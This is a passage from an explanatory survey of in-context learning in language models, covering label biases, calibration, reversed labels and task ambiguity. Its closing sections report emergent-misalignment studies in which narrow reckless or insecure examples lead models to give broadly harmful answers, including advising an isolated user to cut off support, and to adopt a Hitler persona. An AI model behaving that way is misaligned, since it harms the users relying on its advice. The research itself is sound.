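and the possible labels are 14 topics, including "artist" and "book". On a balanced set of encyclopedia entries, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, the correlation between a word's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

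An ideal predictor would show some majority bias too, because the labels in a prompt are evidence of how common each class is. After three positive examples out of four, the add-one rule gives a 4/6 chance that the next review is positive, or odds of 2 to 1. This should matter only for unclear reviews. If the wording of a review favours "negative" by 50 to 1, the probability of "negative" should still be 96%. An ideal predictor would not show recency bias when the examples are independent, because their order carries no information about the next label.

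Majority bias may also explain why a single example can lower accuracy. On the encyclopedia entries, the smaller GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36% with no examples to 26% with one, and Zhao and colleagues found that the model often just repeated the label in that example. In the early ascent that Lin and Lee describe, accuracy also dips early, but the cause is that the model retrieves the wrong task.

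Newer models seem less prone to majority bias, though the evidence is limited. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, repeated the test with four film reviews and found a weaker effect in larger and instruction-tuned models.

However, strong preferences between classes persist. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could infer students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI. With labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 "sensing" learners, who prefer concrete facts, but none of the 39 "intuitive" learners, who prefer ideas. Gemini recognised 108 of the sensing learners and 4 of the intuitive ones. Both models had favoured "sensing" without examples, and the examples strengthened that preference. On another pair of styles, the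 examples reversed GPT-4o's preference. These results don't establish that label counts caused the preferences, since the dialogues may contain few signs of an intuitive style.

### How attention heads count labels

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) trace majority and recency bias to a few attention heads. They gave two open models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, prompts with four examples labelled "foo" or "bar", words unrelated to the task. In each model they identified the 12 most important heads, six promoting "foo" and six "bar". On their account, these heads compare the query with each example and copy the labels of the similar ones, much like the kernel smoother described earlier.

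Such a head is sensitive to label counts because softmax weights sum to one. Suppose the two examples of the query's own class have a score of 1 and the two others a score of 0. The correct label then gets

$$\frac{2e}{2e+2}\approx73\%$$

of the attention. If you remove one example of the correct class, its share falls to $e/(e+2)\approx58\%$, although the remaining examples are as similar to the query as before. In both models, removing an example shifted attention in this direction. The explanation for recency bias is that positional encoding raises the scores of later labels. When Yu and Ananiadou removed its effect from these heads, attention moved back towards the earlier ones.

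Disabling the six heads that promote the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Disabling the "foo" heads also raised accuracy to above 99% on prompts where "bar" was correct. The heads affect which label the models favor, so disabling one group makes the models mostly give the other label rather than lose the ability to classify.

The same paper tried to correct both biases inside these heads. Giving the less frequent label extra weight reduced the effect of label counts on accuracy by 22% on average, and removing the positional term reduced the variation between example orders by 17%. Most of the bias remained, and some of it probably arises in earlier layers, where the last position has already taken in more information from nearby examples than from distant ones.

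### Topic vocabulary and long labels

A model can prefer a label because of the subject of the text:

*Knee healed well → healthy, High fever → sick, doctor blood dose ward →*

The last input is a string of unconnected words, but medical words occur more often near "sick" than near "healthy". Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, call this domain-label bias. They measure it by comparing the label probabilities for random English words with those for random words from the task's own texts:

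$$\text{bias}=\frac12\sum_y\big|P(y\mid\text{English words})-P(y\mid\text{task words})\big|.$$

In a test of hate-speech detection on tweets, GPT-J assigned "neutral" and "hate" about equal probabilities when given random English words. When given random words from the tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, a bias of about 0.45 from an even split. The two classes were almost equally common, so the model flagged far too many harmless tweets.

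Adding more examples doesn't fix this. On three tweet-classification tasks, the largest GPT-3 had a macro-F1 score of 51.5 without examples and 48.0 with 16. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, and guessing between two balanced classes scores about 50. Larger versions of GPT-3 also didn't do consistently better than smaller ones on tasks with a strong domain bias.

The length of a label matters as well. Consider a prompt for sorting questions by topic:

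*Who won the cup final? → Sports, How do I treat a cold? → Health, Should I refinance my loan? →*

A language model's probability for a label is the product of the probabilities of the label's tokens, which can put long labels at a disadvantage. For example, the label "Business & Finance" takes at least three tokens. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the label gets 0.135 and ranks below "Sports" at 0.2, even when "Business & Finance" is correct and "Business" is the more likely first word. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B overpredicted short labels such as "Sports" and "Health" on a similar task.

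The obvious repair is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here the cube root of 0.135, or 0.51. But this can overcorrect, because the later tokens of a familiar phrase are easy to predict. For a question about football, the three tokens might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.99. Their geometric mean is 0.35, so "Business & Finance" would now beat "Sports" at 0.2. Llama did overpredict "Business & Finance" after this repair. (Models can also learn from the examples to associate a label with long or short inputs, a separate bias that Schoch and Ji studied in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025).)

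### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to measure the preference and divide it out. They keep the examples but replace the query with content-free text such as "N/A". Any preference the model then shows must come from the label words and the rest of the prompt. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ on the content-free text, the calibrated probability is

$$\tilde p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)/p_0(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)/p_0(y')}.$$

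Suppose the model assigns the content-free text 70% positive and 30% negative, and a real review 60% positive and 40% negative. Dividing the review's probabilities by those of the content-free text gives $0.6/0.7\approx0.86$ and $0.4/0.3\approx1.33$. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 39% positive and 61% negative, so the prediction changes from positive to negative. With two labels, calibration moves the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 70%.

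A shifted threshold is often all that is wrong. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 leaned heavily towards "positive", but a threshold of 68% would have made it 94% accurate. Across tasks, the benefit depends on how strong the bias was and whether the content-free text captures it:

| Model and task | Uncalibrated | Calibrated on content-free text | With an adapted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), news topics, 4 examples | 61.0 | 85.9 | – |
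| GPT-3 (175 billion), film reviews, 8 examples | 95.6 | 95.3 | – |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), three tweet tasks, 8 examples | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, eight tasks with some long labels, 5 examples | 54.2 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

The first two rows give accuracy and the last two give macro-F1. For the tweets, Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the unlabelled tweets, which also removes the domain bias. They found that "N/A" isn't neutral either, since calibrating GPT-J with it on sentiment tasks introduced a bias towards "positive".

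Ordinary calibration fails when labels are long. The product of a long label's token probabilities on content-free text can be tiny, and dividing by it favors the long label for almost every input. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing. In the football example, if content-free text gives "Business & Finance" a mean of 0.40 and "Sports" 0.15, the ratios are 0.89 and 1.33, and "Sports" is chosen. Their method beat the next-best one by 7 to 9 points on average for each of five models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On news topics, however, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 83.8 to 78.0. The five examples there already covered all four labels, so the adjustment was unnecessary.

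All these methods assume that the bias multiplies the odds between two labels by the same factor for every input. They also assume that the labels should have equal probability before the model reads the query. If 70% of the reviews really are positive, a model that starts with a 70% probability for "positive" is correct, and calibration discards useful information. Calibrating with random words from the task's texts doesn't solve this, because in a collection of mostly hateful tweets, the vocabulary would be real evidence for "hate".

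### Whether the labels have to be correct

Calibration changes how readily a model gives each answer, but the model must still link inputs to labels. It can do this using the meaning of the label words, the examples, or both.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) concluded that the examples in a prompt do little to teach a model which label goes with which input. They tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes did more damage. Models that predicted labels directly lost 5 to 16 points when the labels were replaced with random English words. Taking the example text from an unrelated source also hurt most of the models tested. On this view, the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what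 the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

However, random labels only weakly test whether a model learns from the labels in its prompt. In a task with two classes, half of the random labels are still correct by chance, so the examples provide no evidence for any other rule. If every label is reversed, the examples consistently support the opposite rule, and a model that learns from them should reverse its answers.

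In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues found that large models followed reversed labels in the prompt. They gave each model 16 examples per class and scored its answers against the true labels, so an accuracy below 50% means that the model followed the reversed labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and that of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 dropped only to about chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same effect of size in other model families.

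Instruction tuning helped PaLM models learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it also made them rely more on the usual meanings of familiar label words. When the labels in the prompt were reversed, the tuned models no longer followed them often enough to score below chance against the original labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored some of this ability by further training the models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. This training included no reversed labels, so the models had learned more generally to take a label's meaning from the prompt.

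### A preference that weakens but remains

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagree with both camps. They tested the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples that fit in the prompt, and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Random labels almost always made predictions worse on tasks that a model could do at all. For LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label by 0.51, which multiplies its typical probability by 0.6. Such a change can leave accuracy unaffected, because an answer stays correct when its probability falls from 95% to 57%. They add that Min and colleagues used a fixed, small number of examples and mostly small models, both of which make random labels look harmless.

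To rule out recall from training, Kossen and colleagues gave the models private messages written by two of the paper's authors and had them identify who wrote each one. The answers could not have appeared in any training text, yet nearly all the models did better than chance.

On reversed labels, the models' answers agreed with the examples clearly more often than chance, but the models remained less certain than with normal labels. Uncertainty was measured as entropy, which can be at most 1.39 nats for four topics. For LLaMA-2-70B on news topics, the gap in entropy between reversed and normal labels was 1.00 nats. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because the predictions had levelled off by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first but not in the end. When the labels were the arbitrary letters A and B, the models learned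 both assignments equally easily.

A strong prior alone can't easily explain this, since examples soon outweigh it. If labels are correct 90% of the time, each reversed example multiplies the odds in favour of the reversed meaning by 9, so seven are enough to overcome a prior of a million to one. With many more examples, a Bayes predictor would be as certain as it is with normal labels. The lasting gap therefore looks like a Bayes gap, in which the networks handle reversed labels less well, even after detecting them, because they had little training on them.

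The models also gave more weight to recent examples. After equal numbers of normal and reversed examples, they tended to follow whichever rule came last. This differs from the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues described, in which models favour recent label words.

### Later tests with reversed labels

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't reverse the meaning of labels. With eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on film reviews with normal labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. Averaged over eight tasks, accuracy fell from 79.3% with normal labels to 52.8% with reversed ones.

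The paper's main evidence, an "override rate" of exactly zero, shows nothing because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. The model's accuracies put it about halfway between following the true labels and following the reversed ones. On sentiment tasks, one reversed example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, so more examples might have shifted the model further toward the reversed labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues used four times as many examples on two-class tasks.

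Other recent results suggest that smaller models can learn reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers, Mamba-type networks and hybrids of the two, some with little more than a billion parameters, all learned reversed labels on tasks such as hate-speech detection. The models with attention improved most as examples were added. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed many more examples to adopt reversed labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Predictions from a formula based on gradual belief updating had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

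When reversed labels are unavoidable, training on them is more reliable than prompting. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very badly on a navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" swapped. Fine-tuned models did much better, especially when they also had examples in the prompt.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Lin and Lee's distinction for regression, between retrieving a familiar task and learning one from the examples, clarifies much of the dispute. In language models, these are usually called task recognition and task learning. Random labels leave recognition mostly intact because the inputs, the format and the set of labels still identify the task. When the labels are replaced with "foo" and "bar", the model has to learn the task from the examples.

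In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim copied internal activations from one prompt to another in nine models and found signs of separate mechanisms for the type of task and the specific links between inputs and outputs. Copying the output of late feed-forward layers always transferred the type of task. The links transferred 62% of the time, and only when Kim copied the vectors that run from layer to layer.

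Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, offers a theory of how the balance changes during training. The model is a single layer of linear attention for regression tasks scattered around a non-zero average $\mu$. Only two numbers change in training. For long prompts whose examples follow the task $w$, the estimate is in effect

$$\hat w=\alpha\mu+\kappa w,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of recognition and $\kappa$ the strength of learning. Both grow at first. Later, $\kappa$ continues to grow while $\alpha$ falls back to zero, which Lee calls prior forgetting.

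To imitate wrong labels, Lee tests the model with examples from one task and a query from another, both drawn around the same average. Let $s$ be the expected squared distance of a task from $\mu$. With inputs of variance 1, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{matching: }(1-\alpha-\kappa)^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+(1-\kappa)^2s,\qquad\text{mismatched: }(1-\alpha-\kappa)^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+(1+\kappa^2)\,s.$$

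With $\lVert\mu\rVert^2=3$ and $s=1$, three points along a typical course of training give:

| Stage | $\alpha$ | $\kappa$ | Error, matching examples | Error, mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The error on matching examples falls throughout, while the error on mismatched examples falls and then rises. Lee calls this rise "in-context overfitting" and found the same U-shape in a more realistic transformer.

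"Overfitting" is a harsh word for this, because the examples in training always match the query and have no noise, so the Bayes predictor also ignores the average task once there are enough of them. With noisy labels or short prompts, it would keep some of the pull towards $\mu$, so the theory doesn't imply that language models forget what their label words mean. There is also evidence of the opposite change. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that the ability to learn in context with entirely new tokens, for which a model has no stored meaning, appears early in language-model training and then quickly disappears.

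## Examples that fit several rules, and prompts unlike the examples

A prompt can have correct labels, in equal numbers and random order, and still leave the task open:

*A moving, funny film → 1, Cold soup and rude waiters → 0, The best pasta in town →*

The next label is 1 if the labels stand for sentiment, but 0 if they stand for topic, with 1 for films and 0 for restaurants. Si, Friedman and colleagues used prompts like this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) to find out which features a model prefers. In each prompt, either of two features predicted the labels of all 16 examples. The two features predicted different labels for each of the 1,200 test queries, so each answer matched only one of them. A model without a preference would follow each feature about half the time. To limit the effects of order and label bias, they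 shuffled the examples and calibrated the label probabilities.

Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3: the original (davinci) and an instruction-tuned one (text-davinci-002). Both were strongly biased towards using sentiment over features such as topic, length or the final punctuation mark. On toxic comments, neither had a clear bias. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the instruction-tuned model tended to use entailment (whether one sentence follows from the other), while the original tended to use other features, such as the genre of the text or the words the sentences shared. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning had exposed the model to similar tasks, which would make this another case of bias towards tasks common in training.

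They then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature in four ways. They used label words that hinted at the feature (such as "short" and "long" for length), added an instruction, added an explanation to each example, or replaced half the examples with ones that only the chosen feature predicted. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the chosen feature instead of entailment:

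| Chosen feature | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Decisive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 29% | 96% | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| Government text or telephone call | 40% | 98% | 81% | 91% | 85% |
| Sentence length | 27% | 23% | 34% | 54% | 40% |
| Negation | 35% | 34% | 63% | 44% | 35% |
| Shared words | 39% | 36% | 35% | 42% | 52% |

Label words almost settled the model's choice for genre but had no effect for the other features. The most surprising results are in the last column, where entailment predicted only half the labels, no better than chance, while the chosen feature predicted all 16. Even a Bayes predictor that expected one label in ten to be wrong would favour the chosen feature over entailment by a factor of $9^8$, or about 43 million. Yet after the eight examples that contradicted entailment, the model still used negation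 only 35% of the time. Either the model's prior for such a rule was close to zero or the model couldn't detect the rule at all, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, so the particular preferences are now mostly of historical interest, but newer models still depend on how well the examples identify the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, which fits both "capital" and "largest city". These rules give different answers for the USA. Adding Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul would rule out "capital".

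Two Qwen3 models were tested on naming the sport associated with a country. With eight examples that fitted several rules, the 30-billion-parameter model was right 16% of the time, compared with 56% when the examples pointed to one rule. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 20% and 60%, so greater size barely helped. A low score with ambiguous examples needn't mean poor inference, because the model may have followed another rule that also fitted them.

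Examples in a prompt can also contradict each other. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes prompts in which a model has to infer an arithmetic operation from several examples, one of them corrupted. The paper suggests that models represent both the correct rule and the corrupted one, and sometimes fail to settle on the correct one.

### A shortcut in the order of the labels

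The order of the labels can be a competing rule. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labeled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line the pair fell. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model predicted the next label in the alternation for every query, even for pairs that had already appeared in the prompt with the other label.

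Alternation fitted the labels as well as the line did, so relying on it is less foolish than it looks. With ten examples of each class, a random order would produce exactly this sequence about once in 185,000 prompts, so a Bayes predictor that allowed for repeating patterns would give it weight too. But if that predictor also assumed that labels never change, it would not rely on the pattern for a pair already labeled in the prompt.

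A cycle of eight labels had little or no effect on the model. With 200 examples per class, such a cycle repeats 50 times and is no more likely to arise by chance than alternation. The model's bias toward alternation, the shorter cycle, resembles Occam's razor, but longer cycles may just be harder for attention heads to detect.

### The same examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Confavreux and colleagues mainly asked whether a model generalises differently when it learns from a prompt than when it is fine-tuned. They used the same pairs of numbers in the same order for both methods, up to 200 per class, and tested all 10,000 possible pairs. The two methods had similar overall accuracy but different patterns of errors.

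The prompted model's boundary was skewed towards the diagonal, the line that separates pairs by which number is larger. The line that best fitted the model's answers was too steep when the true line was at 30° and too shallow when the true line was at 60°. The model also tended to reuse labels for numbers it had seen before. After an example such as (12, 70) → Baz, it was more likely to answer "Baz" for other pairs with 12 first or 70 second.

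Fine-tuning also worked best for horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, but the pull towards the diagonal was weaker than with prompting. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can change the model's prior, while a prompt has to work with it. The prompted biases also appeared in Qwen3-8B and in Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The biases were weaker when adjectives ranging from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers, which suggests that they come partly from familiarity with comparing numbers.

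Fine-tuning also collapsed the model's internal vectors for all inputs into two opposite groups, one per label, while prompting preserved much more information about the individual inputs. Confavreux and colleagues think this difference could explain reports that fine-tuned models generalise less well from few examples. Their own experiment gives that idea little support, since the two methods were about equally accurate, and they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. They report that Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that prompting generalised better on a range of tasks, while other researchers found tasks on which fine-tuning did.

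### Tasks that training left out

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested prompts whose examples, unlike those discussed so far, fit no familiar rule. They trained 12-layer transformers on mixes of two families of functions. In one mix, half the functions were linear with 20 non-zero weights and half were linear with only two. Given 16 examples, the network did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone, so having to choose between families reduced its accuracy almost not at all. On functions with three to seven non-zero weights, its predictions lay between those of the two specialised networks.

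A second mix, of straight lines and cosine waves, shows that transformers cannot always blend the families they know. The network predicted lines and waves well separately. When the examples came from a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable only if one dominated the sum, and erratic otherwise.

Strictly speaking, this failure isn't a Bayes gap, because the ideal predictor for the training distribution gives no answer that the network could have matched. The labels had no noise, so a few examples from such a sum rule out every line and every wave. All the training tasks then have probability zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

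A test with unusual frequencies differs because their prior is small but not zero, so the ideal predictor would overcome it after a few more examples. The waves in training completed one cycle per unit of $x$ on average, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The networks handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones because their training included almost none.

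Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning depends more on how well training covers the possible tasks than on any general ability to extrapolate. Their evidence supports this for small networks and two families at a time. Goddard and colleagues' regression networks did generalise to tasks outside their training region, but only when that region was large. With a language model, it's harder to tell whether training ever included a given task. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning in language models goes beyond memorised text but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

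### Unfamiliar instructions and familiar steps

Tong and colleagues offer a more hopeful theory for two kinds of unfamiliar prompt. In one, a familiar task comes with an unfamiliar instruction. A speaker of Indian English may write "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply", to a model whose training data mostly uses "revert" in code, where it means "undo". If training never paired the word with the task of replying, that task has probability zero given the instruction, and no number of examples can raise it.

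The theory replaces this zero with a finite penalty $C$. It assumes that the model's response changes smoothly along a path from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. The penalty is then at most the distance between their embeddings (the vectors that represent them) times the model's sensitivity along the path. The error after $N$ examples is roughly at most

$$\beta\,e^{\,C-\alpha N}+\varepsilon,$$

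where $\alpha$ is the evidence each example gives for the right task over its closest rival, $\beta$ is a constant that includes the prior, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the real model and the idealised one. With $C=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the exponential factor is 1 after 20 examples and 0.007 after 30.

Repeating the same odd instruction beside every example adds no further penalty, because the copies carry no new information. If every example has a different odd instruction, each adding a penalty $c$, the exponent becomes $(c-\alpha)N$. More examples then help only if $c$ is smaller than $\alpha$.

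The theorem makes three standard assumptions: the list of tasks is finite and includes the right one, examples are independent given the task, and tasks differ enough for examples to distinguish them. Its other two assumptions, the smooth extension and a small $\varepsilon$, are much stronger. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, the training distribution doesn't determine how a model treats an instruction that was never paired with the task in training. The theorem shows that the examples outweigh the instruction if these stronger assumptions hold, but it can't establish that they hold for a given model.

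One test gave Qwen3-235B examples of addition in which another operator replaced the +. When the replacement was always ×, the probabilities of the correct digits changed sharply with each early example, then settled as the prompt grew to 50 examples. When it varied at random among ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating. This matches the predicted difference, but the plotted results are for one fixed query and measure the stability of the predictions, not their accuracy.

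The other kind of unfamiliar prompt asks for a task that training never included but that breaks down into familiar steps. If there are $K$ steps, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\big).$$

Ten steps with an error of 1% each give a total error of at most 10%, but a single step with an error of 30% can make the whole plan fail. The bound applies only if someone supplies the plan, examples that show every intermediate result, and a separate prompt for each step. It doesn't cover how a model would discover the steps. A model could perhaps learn the sum of a line and a wave under these conditions, but Yadlowsky and colleagues' networks were given only the final labels and had to produce the answer in one step.

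To illustrate the result, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six-digit sums and other small operations, then tested it on seven-digit addition. A plan that used only these operations gave steadier probabilities from step to step. When the plan included unfamiliar seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, the model did worse than when it was asked for the answer directly.

### A large test on artificial tasks

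On language tasks, a model can often answer from its training rather than from the examples in the prompt. To prevent this, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of zeros or whether a sequence of moves leads out of a maze. The study collected 1.89 million predictions each from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, using prompts with up to 100 examples and several styles of instruction.

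Accuracy rose with the number of examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful in a typical prompt. On one maze task, average accuracy without instructions rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format, because the main analysis counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Accuracy also varied widely between similar tasks. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but 63% for checking a path through a maze, although both tasks need only the simplest kind of automaton.

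An instruction made of random words eventually did nearly as well as a meaningful one. Tong and colleagues' theory predicts this for a single strange instruction, because the examples outweigh its fixed penalty. When random words also replaced the reasoning steps inside the examples, average accuracy was only 23%. This resembles the theory's harder case, in which every example adds its own disturbance, but many of the answers were also in the wrong format.

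De Wynter then introduced an input shift, changing how the test inputs were generated while keeping the rules. Accuracy fell as the shift grew. On average, it fell 3.5 times as steeply for chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason in steps, as for examples without instructions. But chain-of-thought was the best prompt style on four of the nine tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a weak form of learning because the models rely too much on incidental regularities in the examples.

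The evidence for a general weakness is mixed. The declines were small on average, and for chain-of-thought they varied so much between tasks that their standard deviation exceeded their mean. Conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average accuracy on about half the tasks compared, but they trained on 2,000 examples, while the prompts contained at most 100. The study also excluded reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

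GPT-4o did as well or better on average when every example had a negative label, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from the examples at all. A model can't learn what distinguishes the two classes from such examples, and majority label bias should have lowered its performance. Instructions may have supplied the missing information in most of the prompt styles.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

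The choice between a narrow rule and a broad one matters most when the examples show bad behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the training data included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a security course.

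Later in 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested which features of the context matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 broad questions. Another model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

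The prompt presented the same reckless answers either as question-and-answer examples for the model to continue or as documents to consult. Across ten sets of examples, the question-and-answer format produced misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the topic was money and 32 points more often when it was sports. Human raters who didn't know which format was used confirmed the difference. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model given reckless examples recommended cutting off the user's existing social support.

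Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk. The table covers only the 35 that didn't, and combines two experiments:

| Context | Misaligned answers, money | Misaligned answers, extreme sports |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless answers as examples | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Reckless answers as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Reckless documents, with a request to continue their style | 54.3% | 54.3% |
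| Safe documents of the same length, with the same request | 0% | 0% |

So neither harmful text nor a request to continue was enough alone to produce the effect. The question-and-answer format wasn't enough either, because labeling the pairs as examples of what not to do eliminated the effect.

The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1, at about 11 points for money, and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. With a request to continue, up to 35% of Grok's answers were misaligned when the reckless text appeared as its own earlier replies, but fewer than 2% were when the text appeared as the output of a tool. The source made little difference for Gemini.

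Harmless examples can also make a model's other answers less aligned. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B innocuous facts about Adolf Hitler's life, written as first-person answers on topics like his birthplace and favourite music. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. After about ten, it usually did, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, but its other answers changed much less.

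### Whether a bias towards common tasks explains it

A Bayesian explanation treats the examples as evidence about who is writing. If the prior odds of a persona are 1 to 729 and each fact triples those odds, the persona's probability is 4% after three facts, 50% after six and 96% after nine. This gives the S-shaped curve that Berczi and colleagues observed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* uses the same idea, but with evidence that grows more slowly than the number of examples $N$, in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a fitted constant.

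Berczi and colleagues also argue, from Occam's razor, that a single persona is a more probable explanation for a birthplace, a taste in music and a daily habit than a separate explanation for each. This works for varied biographical facts but not for eight reckless answers about money, because "reckless about everything" and "reckless about money" fit those answers equally well, just as sentiment and topic both fitted the labels in the reviews. The choice then depends on the prior, and training text may well contain more generally reckless characters than people who are careful about everything except money.

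Fine-tuning results give some support for this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal vectors that exists before any harmful training. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment. A Bayes predictor would respond the same way, because recklessness in several subjects is evidence against a narrow explanation.

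A general change may also be easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the prior. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only in the narrow task, but that the general solution, misbehaving broadly, is more stable and efficient. This finding is about changes to the weights, so it doesn't directly explain how models learn from examples in a prompt.

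The prompt experiments fit the Bayesian account in some respects. Advice in the assistant's own earlier replies is strong evidence about how it behaves, while the same advice quoted in a document is weak evidence. Berczi and colleagues also found that the persona didn't change after up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, and these facts don't point to a well-known character. Biases towards certain positions or frequent labels explain much less, because Liu and colleagues kept the text and order of the harmful answers the same in both formats.

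In Gemini, however, examples of reckless advice about money had the greatest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them, and less in longer prompts, as refusals became more common. If the examples only accumulated as evidence, more of them should have strengthened the effect. Safety training may have taught the model to recognise long runs of harmful text, which a theory with only a prior over personas leaves out. The models that showed no effect may have a much stronger prior for the assistant persona, but nobody has measured it. Liu and colleagues also point out that ordinary instruction following would explain why a request to continue harmful text leads to harmful answers. That explanation is less convincing for the prompts that contained only examples, because they contained no instruction to be reckless about subjects other than money.
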